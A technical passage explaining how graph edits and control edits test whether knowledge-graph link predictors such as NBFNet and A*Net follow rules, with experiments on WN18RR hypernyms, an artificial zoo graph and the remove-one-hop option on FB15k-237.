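A fall in France's score could have several explanations besides the birthplace rule. The model may count connections, giving a country a higher score when more two-edge paths link it to Anna, whatever relations those paths contain. It may favour popular countries, meaning those that appear in many facts. Or it may have memorised the answer and ignore the graph. An embedding model could easily memorise the answer, but NBFNet has no weights for individual entities, so it would have to recognise Anna and France by their links.

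The table lists what each explanation predicts for the score of citizenOf(anna, france):

| Edit | Uses the rule | Counts connections | Favours popular entities | Has memorised the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete cityOf(lyon, france) | falls | falls | falls | no change |
| Delete cityOf(paris, france) | no change | falls | falls | no change |
| Replace cityOf(lyon, france) with hasConsulateOf(lyon, france) | falls | no change | no change | no change |
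| Add bornIn(anna, nice) | no change or rises | rises | no change | no change |

Deleting cityOf(lyon, france) by itself rules out only memorisation. Comparing it with the deletion of cityOf(paris, france) also tests whether the model counts connections or favours popular countries. Such a model should respond about equally to both deletions, because each removes one fact about France and one path from Anna to France. Neither explanation can account for a net effect of −1.9.

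Swapping the relation is the most informative single edit. After the swap, Lyon is a foreign city with a French consulate, but France still appears in as many facts and has as many connections to Anna as before. The score should therefore fall only if the model uses the rule. However, the new relation could have its own effect, because a model might treat a consulate as evidence that Lyon is not in France, so it is better to try several replacement relations. Replacing bornIn(anna, lyon) with visited(anna, lyon) tests the other condition in the rule's body in the same way.

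Adding a second birthplace in France is a less useful test of the rule, because a model that uses the rule could respond in two ways. If it applies the rule strictly, one suitable city is enough, so adding Nice should change nothing. If it adds up the evidence from every path that fits the rule, as in the hand calculation, the score would rise, as it does for a model that counts connections. The edit does distinguish counting connections from favouring popular countries, because cityOf(nice, france) was already in the graph and France gains no new facts.

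A trained network can do several of these things at once. For example, it might add 2 points for the rule and 0.2 for each connection. The sizes of the changes would then indicate how much each contributes.

### Edits with retraining

All the edits so far leave the weights unchanged, so they test the function that a particular network has learned. Changing the training facts and retraining the model tests how the learned function depends on the data.

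The two kinds of edit can be combined. A researcher could randomly shuffle the citizenships in the training graph, so that birthplaces no longer predict them, then retrain the network and repeat the test on Anna. If deleting cityOf(lyon, france) no longer lowers France's score, the original network learned the effect from the training data. If the score still falls, the effect comes from something else. The architecture is a possible cause, because the deletion changes even an untrained NBFNet's scores.

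Accuracy after retraining is harder to interpret. If a researcher deletes all bornIn facts and the retrained network predicts citizenship as well as before, the original network may still have relied on birthplaces. The new one could have learned to use people's languages or employers instead.

Retraining also adds noise, because the initial weights, the order of the training facts and the corrupted facts are random. Betz and colleagues trained A\*Net ten times on an artificial graph with a single test fact, and the reciprocal rank for the tail query averaged 0.93 with a standard deviation of 0.20. If a fact's score has a standard deviation of 0.5 between runs, the difference in score between one original and one retrained network has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2 ≈ 0.71, even if the edit does nothing. With ten networks of each kind, the standard deviation of the difference between their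 average scores falls to 0.22.

### What can go wrong

A model may use a rule even if deleting the rule's body doesn't change the score, because other paths can support the same fact. Suppose a model gives citizenOf(anna, france) a score of 1 if at least one of two paths exists, and 0 otherwise. Deleting only one path leaves the score at 1, while deleting both lowers it to 0. To avoid missing the rule, the tester can choose facts with a single supporting path, delete all known supporting paths together, or add the rule's body for a person who has no other links to the country.

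*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026) summarizes a distinction common in work on explanations, between necessary and sufficient sets of edges. A set of edges is necessary to the extent that removing it makes the prediction worse, and sufficient to the extent that the prediction stays the same when only those edges remain. In the example with two paths, each path is sufficient but neither is necessary.

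Some edits produce graphs unlike anything in training. *F-Fidelity* (2024) compares this to blacking out parts of a photograph. The result doesn't look like a natural image, so a changed prediction may only mean that the model handles strange inputs badly. If someone deletes both of Anna's links, she is an isolated node, and France's score is little evidence of how the model uses birthplaces. Small edits reduce the problem. Some researchers instead retrain or fine-tune the model on graphs with missing edges to make such graphs familiar, but then they are testing a different model from the one they set out to explain.

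Added facts should be plausible as well. In *Counterfactual Reasoning with Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Zellinger, Stephan and Roth (2024) tested embedding models on rules with two facts in the body by adding a hypothetical fact that completes the body. In one example, Elvis Presley becomes a citizen of Denmark, so by the rule he speaks Danish. They allowed an entity in a position only if it already appeared there with the same relation, which permits cityOf(lyon, italy) but not cityOf(lyon, emma). As controls, they checked that the models still accepted true facts both near the edit and far from it, and still rejected randomly corrupted ones.

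They also asked people to judge these scenarios. A majority agreed with the rule's conclusion in only 58.2% of 306 cases, but agreed that distant facts would stay true in 99.7%. So when a model doesn't apply a rule in a hypothetical scenario, its prediction may be more sensible than the rule's conclusion.

An edit can also touch several patterns at once. Removing cityOf(lyon, france) switches off the birthplace rule, but also any rule about people who live or work in Lyon. Betz and colleagues suggest such overlaps as one reason why some scores in their experiments moved against the predicted direction. One remedy uses the fact that the birthplace rule needs both facts of its body. The tester scores citizenOf(anna, france) with both facts, with each one alone and with neither, and computes

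interaction = s(both) − s(only bornIn) − s(only cityOf) + s(neither)

If each fact adds its own amount to the score, the interaction is 0. Suppose the score is 2.6 with both facts, 0.3 and 0.5 with each fact alone, and 0.2 with neither (invented numbers). The interaction is then 2.0, so most of the effect depends on having both facts together. A model that only counts connections would also produce an interaction, because a path needs both of its edges, so the tester still has to swap relations to rule this out.

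A poor control edit can make the effect of any test edit look large. Deleting a fact in a distant part of the graph barely changes France's score, while almost any edit near Anna changes it more. A good control resembles the test edit in everything except the rule. It involves the same entities, a similar number of facts and, ideally, the same kinds of relation. For example, when Betz and colleagues tested the effect of adding a direct link between source and candidate, their control gave each of the two entities a new link to some other entity. Even suitable controls can change scores. On WN18RR, adding a fact that switched on a negative pattern lowered NBFNet's scores by 3.86 on average, while the control edits lowered them by 0.64.

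Finally, a test on a sample of facts cannot establish a universal rule, and showing that a rule holds on every graph requires a proof. If 1,000 randomly chosen edits all move the score in the predicted direction, the true share of exceptions could still be as high as 3/1,000, or 0.3%, at 95% confidence, by a standard rule of thumb. That limit applies only to facts like those in the sample. The network might behave differently for people with two birthplaces, or on another graph. A tester can search for exceptions deliberately and limit the claim to the kinds of fact tested. Betz and colleagues accordingly describe their findings as tendencies of the models, not as the strict execution of a rule.

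### Searching for an edit instead of a rule

Much of the research on editing graphs aims to explain single predictions rather than to show that a model uses a rule. A counterfactual explainer is a program that searches for the smallest edit to the graph that changes a given prediction. For Anna, it might find that France would lose first place without cityOf(lyon, france). Several such methods exist for link prediction; *From Explanations to Interventions* (2026) mentions one that searches for a single fact to add or delete. Most explainers, however, are for networks that classify nodes or whole graphs.

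Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks*, compared six explainers. Their simplest dataset has 1,000 random graphs with about 25 edges each. Each graph contains either a ring of five nodes or a shape like a house, and the network has to predict which. They added a baseline without any learning, which tries combinations of up to two deletions and two additions until the prediction flips. Five of the explainers and the baseline ran on this dataset:

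| Method | Predictions flipped | Average number of edits | Share of edits that touch the ring or house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 1.0 | 60% |
| CF² | 79% | 5.1 | 59% |
| GCFExplainer | 100% | 4.3 | 45% |
| D4Explainer | 88% | 36.7 | 44% |
| RSGG-CE | 96% | 8.5 | 32% |
| GIST | 57% | 29.6 | 27% |

The baseline needed only one edit per graph, and in 40% of cases this edit didn't touch the shape that determines the correct answer. Villia and colleagues count edits away from the shape as a weakness of the explainers, but the network may rely on something else, in which case these edits correctly reflect what it uses. The edits may also have produced strange graphs, on which the network's answers mean little. The search alone can't distinguish these possibilities. A test of a stated hypothesis could distinguish them by breaking the ring or house in many graphs and comparing the effect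 with that of similar edits elsewhere.

The explainer also chooses its edit *because* the edit changes the prediction. About 50 billion facts could be added to FB15k-237, and even a model that follows sensible rules most of the time will probably give odd predictions after a few of those additions. An edit test avoids this selection because the rule determines the edit before anyone has seen its effect.

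A search can avoid odd edits by considering only plausible ones. In *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, Villia, Gouidis and colleagues (2026) do this by training a link predictor to propose the edges to add.

Explainers can still help find rules to test. If the smallest edits for many citizenship queries delete a cityOf fact about the person's birthplace, that suggests the birthplace rule. The researcher can then test the rule, with control edits, on people not included in the search.

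## Does NBFNet learn that an entity can have only one link of a given kind?

For at least one relation in WN18RR, NBFNet learns something close to a rule that an entity can have only one link of that kind. It scores a candidate much lower if the candidate already has a link of the kind in the query, but it doesn't apply the pattern strictly. Betz and colleagues looked for the effect first in a small artificial graph, where little else could lead to the right answer, and then in WN18RR.

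### A ring of students

The artificial graph describes 100 students on a trip to the zoo. Every student visits the zoo and follows one other student, so the follows facts form a ring. One stretch of it runs from Sandy to Lisa, Bobby, Anna and Mike. (This Anna has nothing to do with the one born in Lyon.) Betz and colleagues removed the fact follows(bobby, anna) and trained several models on the rest. They then tested the models on follows(?, anna) and follows(bobby, ?). Since there is only one test fact, they trained each model ten times and averaged the results:

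| Model | MRR, head query | MRR, tail query | MRR, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based model | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| ComplEx (an embedding model) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| NBFNet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A\*Net | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The rule-based model and ComplEx do no better than chance. Betz and colleagues put chance at about 0.02, which is 1 divided by the average rank of 50.5. The average reciprocal rank of a random guess is actually about 0.05, but with ten runs the difference is well within the noise.

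In a drawing of the graph, Bobby is the obvious answer to who follows Anna because he stands next to the gap, but it is harder to name a fact that supports this answer. Followers visit the zoo and usually have a follower of their own. Both facts are true of Bobby, but they are also true of the other candidates. Facts like these can rule out the zoo as an answer, but they can't pick one student.

Bobby is the only student who doesn't already follow someone, and nobody in the graph follows two people. A model can therefore rank Bobby first by lowering everyone else's score. Betz and colleagues give a simple way to do this. They assign each student a random score between 0 and some small number ε, then subtract ε + 1 from the score of every student who already follows somebody. With ε = 1, Bobby's score is between 0 and 1, and all the others are between −2 and −1.

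It isn't obvious how a network could learn this, since the training graph contains no second student who follows nobody. The likely answer is in the training procedure. While NBFNet learns from follows(sandy, lisa), the procedure hides that fact. At that moment Sandy follows nobody, just like Bobby in the test. The corrupted facts put other students in Sandy's place, and many of those students still follow someone. So the loss goes down if the network gives low scores to students who already follow someone and high scores to those who don't. (For the ranking, a penalty for one group and a bonus for the other amount to the same thing.)

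NBFNet can detect the difference because Sandy receives a message from Lisa along the inverse of the follows link, just as David received one from Austria in the citizenship example. AnyBURL has no negative rules, and ComplEx doesn't take the graph as input. When Betz and colleagues gave the rule-based model an extra feature for students who already follow someone, it too ranked Bobby first in every run.

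They also added a fact in which Bobby follows a random student other than Anna, then retrained the networks. The MRR collapsed, as expected from the pattern, because Bobby now looks like everyone else.

A simple preference for candidates with few links could also explain the collapse. In the original graph, Bobby appears in two facts (Lisa follows him and he visits the zoo), while most other students appear in three, so this preference would rank him first. The added fact would remove his advantage. But a variation that Betz mentions in a footnote is evidence against this explanation. When the graph includes additional students who each follow one random student, the networks' results for the head query stay the same. Bobby still ranks first, although many of the additional students presumably have no followers and so appear in no more facts than he does.

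### The only-one-tail rule

Betz and colleagues generalize the pattern to what they call the only-one-tail rule. For a relation p, it states:

∀x, y: (∃z: z ≠ y and p(x, z)) → ¬p(x, y)

In words, if x has a tail z other than y, then p(x, y) is false. The printed definition leaves out the condition z ≠ y. Without it, z could be y, and every fact p(x, y) would imply its own negation.

The rule is useful for head queries. In follows(?, anna), each candidate takes the place of x, so the rule excludes some candidates and not others. In a tail query such as follows(bobby, ?), x is the source entity. If Bobby already followed someone, that would count against all the other candidates equally and wouldn't change their order. (To answer the tail query in the zoo graph, the networks need the mirror image of the rule, which is that a student has only one follower.)

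Relations that obey the rule are N-to-1, which means many heads can share a tail, but each head has only one tail. Researchers often use this label more loosely. Zhu and colleagues, for instance, count a relation as having "one" tail per head if the average is below 1.5, so a relation they label N-to-1 can still break the rule many times.

### Hypernyms

The most relevant relation in WN18RR is hypernym, which links a word meaning to a broader one, as in hypernym(red, color) and hypernym(blue, color). According to Betz and colleagues, hypernym is strictly N-to-1, meaning that each head entity in the training set has exactly one hypernym. A word that has a hypernym in the training graph is also never the right answer to a head query in the test set, such as hypernym(?, color).

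This is true of how WordNet stores information, but not of word meanings in general. Cheng, Schlichtkrull and Emerson (2023), in *Are Embedded Potatoes Still Vegetables?*, point out that WordNet lists only direct hypernyms. It contains hypernym(potato, solanaceous vegetable) and hypernym(solanaceous vegetable, vegetable), but users have to infer that a potato is a vegetable. The benchmark therefore counts potato as a wrong answer to hypernym(?, vegetable). A model that lowers potato's score because it already has a hypernym does better on the benchmark, even though a potato is a vegetable in ordinary English.

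Cheng and colleagues also note that WordNet's makers intended its lists of relations to be complete, whereas Freebase has many gaps. If WordNet's lists are nearly complete, a noun with no hypernym in the training graph often has one that the benchmark's makers held back. Similarly, Bobby follows nobody in the graph only because Betz and colleagues removed that link to test the models on it. In a graph with many accidental gaps, a missing hypernym would be weaker evidence that one had been held back.

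### Where the gap lies

To find out where NBFNet beats rules on WN18RR, Betz and colleagues split the results by relation and by direction of the query:

| Model | All queries | Tail queries | Head queries | Head queries for hypernym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based model | 0.504 | 0.532 | 0.476 | 0.129 |
| NBFNet | 0.551 | 0.561 | 0.541 | 0.274 |
| A\*Net | 0.551 | 0.559 | 0.543 | 0.280 |

NBFNet's lead in MRR is 0.065 for head queries but only 0.029 for tail queries. Most of the lead on head queries comes from hypernym, which accounts for 1,251 of the 3,134 test facts. The models do equally well on the next largest relation, which links words that derive from one another and has 1,074 facts. The third largest has only 253.

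Symmetry explains the tie on the second relation, which *Predicting Semantic Relations using Global Graph Properties* (2018) lists as one of four symmetric relations in WN18RR. If one word is derivationally related to another, the reverse is also true, so a one-line rule can find the answer whenever the reversed fact is in the training graph. A rule miner like AnyBURL can easily learn that rule. Hypernym has no comparable rule because color is a hypernym of red, but not the reverse.

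Betz and colleagues then calculated what the rule-based model's overall MRR would be if it matched NBFNet on hypernym head queries and stayed the same on everything else. Hypernym head queries make up 1,251 of the 6,268 test queries:

0.504 + (0.274 − 0.129) × 1,251/6,268 = 0.533

This closes more than 60% of the gap between 0.504 and 0.551.

NBFNet has a similar advantage over embedding models on FB15k-237. For head queries on relations that are N-to-1 in the looser sense, Zhu and colleagues report an MRR of 0.165, about twice that of TransE (0.079) and RotatE (0.081). The only-one-tail rule might contribute to the advantage, but Betz and colleagues tested a different pattern on FB15k-237.

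The calculation for WN18RR shows where NBFNet is better, but not why. NBFNet could have learned more about what makes one word broader than another, for example by combining more paths. If it uses the only-one-tail rule, its scores should change when a candidate gains or loses a hypernym.

### Adding and deleting hypernyms

Betz and colleagues made both kinds of edit once for each of the 1,251 hypernym test facts, without retraining the model. They looked only at the scores from head queries. The examples below use invented entities.

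They first scored a test fact such as hypernym(red, color). Red has no hypernym in the training graph, so the rule doesn't yet apply to it. To make the rule apply, they added a hypernym link from red to a random entity, such as hypernym(red, piano), and scored hypernym(red, color) again. If the model uses the rule, the score should fall. The control edit also linked red to a random entity, but with a different relation, as in has_part(red, piano).

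The test facts have no competing hypernym to delete, so to switch the rule off, Betz and colleagues constructed a false fact for each one. They picked a random training fact, such as hypernym(potato, solanaceous vegetable), and combined its head with the tail of the test fact to get hypernym(potato, color). Then they deleted potato's real hypernym and checked whether the false fact's score went up. The control edit kept that hypernym and deleted some other fact about potato.

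The table gives the average scores and changes, with standard deviations after the ± sign:

| Edit | Model | Score before | Change | Change under control edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a second hypernym | NBFNet | 2.39 | −3.86 ± 1.35 | −0.64 ± 0.84 |
| Add a second hypernym | A\*Net | 3.53 | −2.89 ± 1.93 | −0.68 ± 0.82 |
| Delete the hypernym | NBFNet | −3.94 | +2.70 ± 0.94 | +0.41 ± 0.54 |
| Delete the hypernym | A\*Net | −2.79 | +1.54 ± 1.57 | +0.10 ± 0.55 |

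All four averages are in the direction the rule predicts and several times larger than under the control edit. For NBFNet, the effects after subtracting the control are −3.22 and +2.29.

NBFNet converts a score s to a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A true fact with the average score of 2.39 has a probability of 92%. Adding a second hypernym lowers this to 19%, while the control edit lowers it only to 85%. A false fact with the average score of −3.94 has a probability of 2%. Removing the competing hypernym raises this to 22%, while the control edit raises it only to 3%.

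The two experiments together also allow a comparison between the rule and the rest of the evidence. These are NBFNet's average scores before and after the edits:

| | No other hypernym in the graph | Another hypernym in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| True fact | 2.39 | −1.47 |
| False fact | −1.24 | −3.94 |

In NBFNet, a false fact with no competitor scores slightly higher on average than a true fact with one. So one extra hypernym can outweigh everything else that distinguishes hypernym(red, color) from a random combination like hypernym(potato, color). This comparison is rough, because the true and false facts are about different words. In A\*Net, the other evidence counts for more, and a true fact with a competitor still scores higher than a false fact without one (0.64 compared with −1.25).

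A\*Net's response to deletions is also the least consistent of the four. The standard deviation of its score changes is as large as their average, so if the changes followed a bell curve, about one score in six would have fallen. This may be partly because deletions affect A\*Net's search.

### From scores to rankings

The added hypernyms also changed the rankings. The test edit and the control edit had these effects on head queries for hypernym:

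| Model | Measure | Original graph | Second hypernym | Control edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBFNet | MRR | 0.274 | 0.088 | 0.227 |
| NBFNet | Hits@1 | 0.197 | 0.066 | 0.159 |
| NBFNet | Hits@10 | 0.428 | 0.131 | 0.374 |
| A\*Net | MRR | 0.281 | 0.121 | 0.242 |
| A\*Net | Hits@1 | 0.207 | 0.081 | 0.169 |
| A\*Net | Hits@10 | 0.420 | 0.192 | 0.371 |

Adding a second hypernym to the right answer lowers NBFNet's MRR below 0.129, the rule-based model's MRR on the original graph. The right answer no longer has an advantage over the many wrong candidates that already had a hypernym before the edit.

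However, NBFNet doesn't apply the rule strictly. A model that did would rank red below every word without a hypernym, no matter how well red fitted the query. NBFNet still ranks the right answer first in 6.6% of the queries and in the top ten in 13.1%. An existing hypernym seems to count heavily against a candidate, but enough evidence in the candidate's favour can outweigh it.

Across all relations, the second hypernym lowers NBFNet's MRR from 0.551 to 0.500 and A\*Net's from 0.551 to 0.514. The control edit lowers them to 0.526 and 0.535. Head queries for hypernym are a fifth of all queries, so they can explain only 0.037 of NBFNet's total fall of 0.051. Results for the other relations didn't change, so the remaining 0.014 presumably comes from tail queries for hypernym. For the control edit, the same calculation attributes about 0.016 of the fall to tail queries. The second hypernym therefore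 harms tail queries no more than an unrelated link does. The only-one-tail rule predicts this, because the extra hypernym in a tail query belongs to the source and counts against all candidates equally.

### What exactly lowers the score?

A second hypernym lowers the score six times as much as the control edit, which adds a link with another relation. NBFNet could have a general tendency to give candidates lower scores for any extra outgoing link, but that can't be the main effect of adding a hypernym. Betz and colleagues drew the control relation at random from the ten others, and the control's standard deviation of 0.84 is too small for one of these relations to matter as much as hypernym. If all ten were equally likely, a single relation with an average effect of −3.86 would push the standard deviation above 1.

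Betz and colleagues suspect that other negative patterns cause the effect of the control edit. For example, one of the relations in WN18RR groups related verbs. If the control edit gives the noun potato such a link, potato looks like a verb, and a verb is a poor answer to hypernym(?, vegetable). They also mention patterns that involve two relations, such as when the tail of one relation is never the head of another. Separate results for each relation would help to identify such patterns, but Betz and colleagues report only the average.

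It is harder to tell whether the score falls because red now has two hypernyms or because the new one is absurd. Hypernym(red, piano) implies that red is a kind of piano, which makes it less likely to be a colour even for a model that allows several hypernyms per word. The control edit doesn't fully account for this, because most relations reveal less than hypernym about what kind of thing a word refers to. The zoo graph is some evidence for the first explanation. Its students are all of the same kind, so following someone else reveals nothing about Sandy that could conflict with her following Anna, but the networks still learned to lower the score for that link.

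On WN18RR, adding a more plausible second hypernym could distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose the test fact is hypernym(potato, solanaceous vegetable) and the tester adds hypernym(potato, vegetable). The two facts fit together well, so if absurd additions are lowering the score, the score should barely fall here and might even rise. If NBFNet has learned the only-one-tail rule, the score should fall a lot.

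The direction of the link needs a separate test. The rule concerns only a word's own hypernyms, so adding a fact in which potato is the hypernym of another word should have no more effect than the control edit. If the effect is much larger, the model may be responding to any extra hypernym link, in either direction.

It's also unclear whether NBFNet has learned which relations allow only one tail. A car has many parts, so a second has_part fact about it should not lower the model's score for a third. If it did, the model would be penalizing repeated links regardless of the relation, and would be right to do so for hypernym only by luck. Another test could give a growing share of the training entities a second hypernym, train a new network each time, and repeat the original edits. If NBFNet learns the rule from the data, its penalty for a second hypernym should shrink as exceptions become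 more common.

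## Why can a direct link between two entities lower NBFNet's score?

A direct link between the source entity and a candidate can lower NBFNet's score for the candidate because of a training option called remove-one-hop. While the network learns from a fact, this option hides all other direct links between the fact's two entities. In the original settings, the option is on for FB15k-237 and off for WN18RR. Betz and colleagues studied its effect first on a small artificial graph, where a direct link should raise the score.

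### Questions and answers

In this graph, students ask a professor questions, and the professor answers them. One student, Anna, has asked a question, and another, Bernd, has not. Betz and colleagues made three copies of this group, each with its own professor, and assigned everyone to the same university. They removed the fact answered(professor, anna) and tested the models on it.

The graph clearly favours Anna over Bernd, because every other student who asked a question has an answer. The rule is:

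asked(X,Y) → answered(X,Y)

(For the story to make sense, X and Y should swap places in one of the two facts, since the student asks and the professor answers. This makes no difference to NBFNet, which can follow every link in both directions.) For the tail query answered(professor, ?), the evaluation filters out the students who already have an answer, so Anna's main competitor is Bernd. These are the averages over ten training runs:

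| Model | MRR, tail query | MRR, head query | MRR, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ComplEx | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| NBFNet, option off | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A\*Net, option off | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| NBFNet, option on | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| A\*Net, option on | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

With remove-one-hop on, NBFNet ranked Bernd above Anna in all ten runs, and A\*Net did so in nine. Anna's question to the professor is the only link that distinguishes her from Bernd, so Betz and colleagues conclude that this link lowers her score. A network that ignored the link would rank Bernd above Anna only by chance, in about half of the runs, and the probability of it doing so in all ten would be about 1 in 1,000.

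The head query answered(?, anna) fits the same explanation. NBFNet's MRR was 0.33 in every run, which suggests that it always ranked the correct professor third. The graph has three professors, and the two without a direct link to Anna probably ranked first and second.

### What the option hides

When NBFNet trains on a fact, the training procedure always hides that fact, and the option determines what else it hides. Suppose the current training fact is answered(professor, lena), where Lena is one of the students with an answer.

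With the option off, only this fact and its reversed copy disappear. Lena's question to the professor stays in the graph, as do the questions from every other student with an answer, so in training a question usually goes together with a true fact. Giving higher scores to students who asked lowers the loss, so the network learns the rule.

Turning the option on also removes Lena's question, so for this training step she has no direct link to the professor, just like Bernd. Every other true answer also loses its direct links when the network trains on it. The network therefore never trains on a true fact whose entities have another direct link, so it cannot learn that a question is evidence of an answer.

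That alone would only make the network ignore questions. To learn a penalty, it must also train on linked candidates that are labeled false, and the corrupted facts can include these. One of them is answered(professor, anna), which counts as false because it is missing from the graph. If Anna's question is visible when the network trains on this fact, the only linked candidates in training are false ones, and lowering their scores reduces the loss. Betz and colleagues point out that giving Anna and Bernd random scores and then subtracting a fixed amount for a direct link would reproduce the rankings.

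Some versions of the training code complicate this explanation. ULTRA is a later link predictor built on NBFNet, and its code for this step is in mgalkin's *base_nbfnet.py*. With the option on, the code hides the direct links between every pair in the current batch, including the pairs in corrupted facts. If answered(professor, anna) is one of those corrupted facts, Anna's question is hidden too. No candidate that enters the loss then has a direct link to the source, so the loss neither rewards nor penalizes such links. When a linked candidate appears in the test, its vector is unlike any the scoring network was trained on, and its score depends on how the network extrapolates.

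If Betz and colleagues' networks were trained this way, that would explain why they failed to learn the rule, but not why a linked candidate's score falls so consistently. Betz and colleagues write that the behaviour is hard to describe exactly and leave the study of the network's internal processes to future work.

The option made almost no difference in the zoo graph from the last section. NBFNet's MRR stayed at 1.00, and A\*Net's was 0.98 instead of 0.97. Two neighbouring students in that graph share only one link, the fact being learned, so the option hides no other links between them.

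### A test set without linked pairs

A network that penalizes direct links should do badly on most graphs, but it has an advantage on FB15k-237 because of how Toutanova and Chen built the dataset.

Toutanova and Chen started from FB15k, in which a direct link in the training set connects the two entities of 80.9% of the test facts. A simple model that uses only such links and learns which relations tend to go together had done very well there, with an MRR of 0.791. To make the task harder, they took the 401 most frequent relations and looked for near-duplicates and inverses, meaning relations that shared at least 97% of their entity pairs. They kept one relation from each such group, which left 237.

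Then they removed every validation and test fact whose two entities had a direct link in the training set. For example, if livesIn(bernd, nice) is a training fact, worksIn(bernd, nice) cannot be a test fact. This step was meant to remove trivial cases that the search for duplicates had missed. The simple model's MRR on the new dataset was 0.063.

Toutanova and Chen acknowledge that such links could legitimately occur in a realistic setting. When they explain their simple model, they give the example that someone who lives in a city is also likely to work there.

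The dataset sizes allow an estimate of how many facts this last step removed. Limiting the relations to 237 cut the training set from 483,142 facts to 272,115, which is 56% of its original size. The same reduction would have left about 33,300 of the 59,071 test facts, but the final test set has only 20,466. So the last step probably removed about 38% of the remaining test facts because their entities had a direct link. The same calculation gives 38% for the validation set.

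Betz and colleagues call the resulting regularity the only-one-link rule. For a queried relation q, it states:

∀x, y: (∃p: p ≠ q and p(x, y)) → ¬q(x, y)

In words, if some other relation already links x to y, then q(x, y) is false. (Their definition also allows p to be limited to a chosen set of relations. The dataset's construction goes further than the formula, because it excludes links from y to x too.)

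The rule holds without exception from the training set to the test set, for all 237 relations, but not within the training set, where one person can both live and work in Nice. For the query worksIn(bernd, ?), a model can therefore exclude every city that the training set already links to Bernd, even though those cities would otherwise be among the strongest candidates.

The only-one-tail rule for hypernyms also holds within the training set of WN18RR, so a model can learn it from examples. No model can learn the only-one-link rule from the training facts of FB15k-237 alone, because many of them contradict it. But with remove-one-hop on, training hides these counterexamples whenever they come up as true facts.

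### Adding and deleting direct links

Betz and colleagues tested whether the networks penalize direct links on FB15k-237 by editing the graph without retraining the networks, as they had on WN18RR. The networks had the standard settings, with the option on.

For each test fact, such as worksIn(clara, nice), they added a direct link between the two entities with a randomly chosen relation. This could produce a nonsensical fact like hasConsulateOf(clara, nice). They scored worksIn(clara, nice) before and after the edit, as an answer to both the head query and the tail query. The control edit added two facts, one linking Clara to a random entity and one linking a random entity to Nice.

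No test fact has a direct link to delete, so for the opposite edit they constructed facts that do. For the tail query, they picked a training fact that ends in the same entity as the test fact, such as livesIn(bernd, nice), and replaced its relation with the test fact's to get worksIn(bernd, nice). They scored this new fact, deleted livesIn(bernd, nice), and scored the new fact again. As a control, they instead deleted a fact about Nice that didn't involve Bernd.

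They kept only constructed facts with fairly high scores, so that these would be somewhat realistic. The stated cut-off is a score of 1, but this can't be right for NBFNet, because its average score for these facts was 0.97. Some of the constructed facts may be true, since worksIn(bernd, nice) is the kind of fact that Toutanova and Chen removed from the test set.

| Edit | Query | Model | Score before | Change | Change under control edit |
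|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a direct link | Tail | NBFNet | 2.91 | −1.78 ± 2.20 | −0.08 ± 0.33 |
| Add a direct link | Tail | A\*Net | 2.89 | −2.44 ± 2.32 | −0.05 ± 0.68 |
| Add a direct link | Head | NBFNet | 1.55 | −1.31 ± 1.88 | −0.05 ± 0.27 |
| Add a direct link | Head | A\*Net | 1.20 | −1.90 ± 1.81 | −0.04 ± 0.51 |
| Delete a direct link | Tail | NBFNet | 0.97 | +1.49 ± 1.49 | −0.01 ± 0.11 |
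| Delete a direct link | Tail | A\*Net | 1.07 | +1.73 ± 1.59 | −0.01 ± 0.06 |
| Delete a direct link | Head | NBFNet | 0.82 | +1.30 ± 1.53 | −0.02 ± 0.12 |
| Delete a direct link | Head | A\*Net | 0.96 | +1.87 ± 1.49 | −0.01 ± 0.05 |

All eight averages have the sign that the only-one-link rule predicts. For a true fact with an average score in NBFNet's tail queries, adding a link lowers the probability from 95% to 76%, while the control edit lowers it only to 94%.

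The control edits have much less effect on FB15k-237 than on WN18RR, where adding one unrelated link lowered NBFNet's scores by 0.64. This is probably because the average entity in FB15k-237 appears in about 37 training facts, compared with about 4 in WN18RR, so one or two more change little.

Adding a link didn't lower every score, and the standard deviations are large. If the changes for tail queries followed a bell curve, about one in five of NBFNet's scores would have risen, and about one in seven of A\*Net's. The averages are precise, because with 20,466 test facts the standard error of NBFNet's average change of −1.78 is only about 0.02. So the spread reflects real differences between facts.

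Betz and colleagues suggest that an added link may also complete some positive pattern. With the option on, training included no true facts that could teach the networks that one direct link supports another, so these patterns would have to be longer paths that include the new link as one step. The spread for the deletions may also arise because some pairs of entities have more than one direct link. If Bernd has two links to Nice and the edit deletes one, the only-one-link rule still applies to him, so there is no reason to expect a higher score.

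### The same edit with the opposite result

Betz and colleagues then trained both networks again with remove-one-hop off and repeated the additions. These are the effects on MRR over head and tail queries:

| Model | Remove-one-hop | Original graph | Direct link added | Control edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBFNet | on | 0.416 | 0.287 | 0.410 |
| NBFNet | off | 0.371 | 0.454 | 0.368 |
| A\*Net | on | 0.412 | 0.256 | 0.410 |
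| A\*Net | off | 0.370 | 0.406 | 0.368 |

Betz and colleagues used their knowledge of the true test fact to choose which two entities to link, so the added link points to the right answer. No wrong candidate received a new link. A model that treats any connection as a sign of relatedness should therefore do better after the edit. With the option off, the share of queries in which NBFNet ranks the right answer first rises from 27.1% to 33.9%. With the option on, adding the link reduces that share from 32.4% to 18.4%.

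This reversal is the strongest control in the study. With the option off, the right answers move up, even though the architecture, the training facts and the kind of edit are the same, so the penalty must come from the training procedure. The experiment with the option on could not show this by itself. Most of the added facts are nonsense, and the networks might give low scores to anything near a nonsensical fact. The penalty might also come from the extra connections and new paths of every length that a link creates, or from message passing handling direct links badly. But these explanations would apply equally with the option off, where there is no penalty.

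The hypernym experiments have no comparison of this kind, which is why the absurdity of the added facts remains a possible explanation there.

Two networks with the same architecture and training facts respond to the same edit in opposite ways, so we need to ask whether each trained network has learned a rule, not just whether NBFNet has.

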